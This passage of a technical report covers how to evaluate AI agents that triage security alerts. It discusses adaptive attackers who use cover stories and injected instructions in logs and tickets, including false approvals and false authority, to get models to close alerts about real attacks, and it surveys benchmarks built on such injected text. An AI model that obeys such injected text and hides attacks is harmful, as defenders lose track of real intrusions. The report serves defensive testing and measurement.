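Adding the scores into one number can also hide the problem. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) rewarded agents that contain attacks with one point for each correct containment and subtracted half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap. GPT-5.2 earned 3.07 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 2.37, even though GPT-5.2 acted against something harmless in nearly twice as many episodes. Part of that gap is fair, because Sonnet 4.5 often failed to act at all. But a company that can't go a day without its billing system might still prefer Sonnet 4.5, and it would pick the wrong model if it relied on the totals. Barnes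 warns against using the reward alone to decide on deployment.

It is better to set a limit for each score in advance, such as losing at most 5% of detected attacks and spending at most two hours a day on false alarms. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to check, Canale's pipeline with Gemini 4 cut this work from about three hours a day to one. The analysts' time should also include undecided cases, because someone in a SOC has to investigate them. Zhang counted these cases as errors, which makes sense when measuring accuracy.

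### Closed alerts and lost cases

Suppose the branch-office attack raises three alerts: one about the web server, one about the database account and one about the large transfer through the router. If the model closes the first two, an analyst can still discover the attack from the third. If it closes all three, the case is lost. Now suppose two models each triage ten such attacks:

| Model | What it does | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
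|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closes two alerts from every attack | 20 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| B | Closes all three alerts from three attacks | 9 of 30 | 3 of 10 |

Judged by closed alerts, model B looks more than twice as safe, yet it is the only one that lets attacks disappear.

In Canale's complete pipeline, the small model trained with reinforcement learning closed 118 alerts that showed part of an attack, only nine more than Gemini 4, but it lost four attacks and Gemini 4 lost none.

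Counting lost cases also has a weakness, because a case doesn't count as lost if any alert remains. The router alert might arrive an hour late or look like a routine backup. The team should therefore record when the first remaining alert reached the queue, and ask an analyst who has seen only that alert whether it shows an attack.

### What a test without successes proves

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with no successes, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

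*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a success | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits are lower than the 41% and 14% given earlier for 7 and 25 cases because they are one-sided. The earlier figures came from two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The trials have to be different incidents. Running the branch-office attack 299 times would mostly measure resistance to that one attack. Model calls are cheap (Canale paid $6.03 for 470 calls to Gemini 4), so staging enough different attacks is probably the main expense. A team that can stage only 50 should report the 6% limit along with the zero.

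### Attackers who try again

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Canale's adaptive attacker got Flash-Lite to close six of 27 cases (22%) on the first attempt, which would give 86% after eight attempts. The measured figure was 56%, because each later attempt succeeded on only about 7% or 8% of the remaining cases.

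Differences between cases could explain this. If attacks succeeded with the first plausible story in 16% of cases and had an 8% chance of succeeding at each attempt in the others, the total success rates after one, four and eight attempts would be 23%, 40% and 57%. Canale measured 22%, 37% and 56%.

Attempts that depend on each other could produce the same numbers. An attacker that keeps revising one story about urgent maintenance may keep failing for the same reason, even though a different story would have worked. To tell the two explanations apart, the team could start several new attackers on the cases the first one failed to close. If some succeed quickly, the first attacker's attempts were too alike. If they all fail on the same cases, those cases are probably harder.

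Gemini 4's results differed even more from the formula's prediction. At 17% per attempt, four independent attempts would have closed 53% of its cases, but the total after four attempts was still 17%.

When cases differ but the attacker learns nothing, the formula overestimates the attacker's success. An attacker who learns from each verdict could do better than the formula predicts. The team therefore has to measure success after each attempt, and report how many attempts the attacker had and what it could see. It would be useful to test one attacker that sees the verdicts and another that has to practise on a separate copy of the model.

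### Simulated analysts and simulated logs

Replacing the model with a simulation would make testing free and exactly repeatable. Pandey and Bhujang compared their simulated analyst, which relies on success rates from earlier research, with gpt-4o-mini on all 48 combinations of injected text, defence and task.

| Task | Correlation with the real model | Average error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
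| Label | 0.22 | 30 percentage points |
| Summary | 0.42 | 27 percentage points |
| Recommendation | 0.47 | 22 percentage points |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulation's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the real results. Each figure here is based on only 16 combinations, so even 0.47 could be due to chance. The worst prediction, mentioned earlier, was a 92% success rate for direct overrides of labels, which never worked in the real tests. For imitated structure in undefended summaries, the simulation predicted 95% and the real rate was 96%, but it underestimated how well that attack would survive the defences. A simulation like this can reveal faults in the test software before anyone pays for model calls, but it can't show whether the pipeline is safe.

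Simulated logs are more useful, but they overstate how well a pipeline performs. In Canale's simulated company, every system keeps logs and the tables linking people to devices and accounts are complete. Canale also ran the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included activity by a red team (people hired to attack the network). Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the detectors found the red team in only one alert, whose evidence covered 19 of 169 attack cases. The red team's logins looked like millions of legitimate ones in which someone used a machine for the first time. The comparison is a little unfair because the laboratory's data came from one kind of log and lacked the identity tables the pipeline relies on, though many companies also have incomplete tables.

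Language models also perform worse on noisier logs. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on computer logs from two exercises run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. On one system, the average share of flagged items that were malicious fell from 84% in the earlier exercise to 24% in the later, noisier one. The test was still easier than real work, because the researchers used the known time of each attack to choose which part of the log the models saw.

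An unrealistic test can also change how an agent behaves. Barnes noticed during development that models took containment actions less often when the evidence lacked realistic information about its source. A crude test could therefore make an agent look more restrained than it would be in use. The best compromise may be to replay the company's own recorded alerts with staged attacks added.

### Attacks that nobody tuned for

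Canale had written 16 of the 26 attack types when tuning the detection rules, and added the other ten afterwards. The detectors found 88% of attacks from the first 16 types but only 17% from the ten added later. In three new simulated worlds the rates were 84% and 19%, so the drop wasn't due to chance.

Some of the drop is due to tuning, since Canale chose the exceptions to the rules using only the first 16 types. But some of the new attacks were harder to detect. For example, bulk copying that appeared in a single database log escaped every pipeline that kept false alarms to a realistic number. Canale then added a check based on how much each account normally reads from each table at each hour, which found 29 of 39 such attacks without raising more false alarms. Because Canale designed the check after seeing those attacks missed, they can no longer serve as unseen attacks.

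Most of the unfamiliar attacks never raised an alert, so a better language model would not have helped much. These undetected attacks also don't count as lost cases, so a team that reported only lost cases could claim a perfect result while missing most new attacks. Teams should report undetected attacks alongside lost cases.

Someone outside the group that tunes the rules should choose the unfamiliar attacks and keep them secret until the settings are final, so that the resulting figure is fair. Each set can be used only once, because the attacks are no longer unfamiliar after the team has fixed what it missed.

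### What current benchmarks include

Most benchmarks for agents that investigate attacks test whether they can find and interpret evidence that an attacker hasn't falsified. Begimher and colleagues designed SIR-Bench to catch "alert parroting", in which an agent only restates the alert, so the benchmark gives credit only for evidence beyond the alert's details. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) staged 29 attack scenarios for *SecLog-Bench* and asked models how far each attack had progressed. In *DiagChain* (2026), agents reconstruct an attack from clean, noisy or raw records, but noisy records don't test whether an agent can withstand deliberate deception.

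A few benchmarks do manipulate the evidence. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that run computer networks, and hides text in firewall logs, alerts, tickets and chat messages. Some of this text is plain commands, but much of it is close to a cover story, with claims of an approval, an emergency or a vendor's authority. LogInject (Karanjai and colleagues) and OpenSec also contain injected text.

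| Benchmark | Task | Manipulated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, from *From Investigation Failures* | Triage with searches in a live SIEM | No |
| SIR-Bench | Investigate cloud incidents | No |
| SecLog-Bench | Judge how far an attack has progressed | No |
| HIDBench | Find attacks in computer logs | No |
| *DiagChain* | Reconstruct an attack | No, but some versions add noise |
| LogInject | Analyse network security logs | Injected instructions |
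| *NetInjectBench* | Operate a network | Injected instructions, false approvals and false authority |
| OpenSec | Investigate and contain an attack | Injected text in every scenario |

None of these studies combines injected instructions, cover stories and falsified detectors with an attacker who adapts. A team would have to build that test from separate studies, for example using the adaptive cover stories from Canale and the corrupted detectors from Zhang.

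SecLog-Bench lets models answer that the evidence is insufficient, as well as choose among three stages of an attack, and for some cases "insufficient" is the correct answer. In one, an application log shows a request to read a password file and a status of 200, which proves that the request arrived but not that the command ran. The best of eight models chose the right answer for only 44% of 216 cases. The branch-office version with conflicting sensors should likewise give full marks to "insufficient evidence, keep the alert open", because a test that accepts only "attack" or "harmless" would reward the model for guessing.
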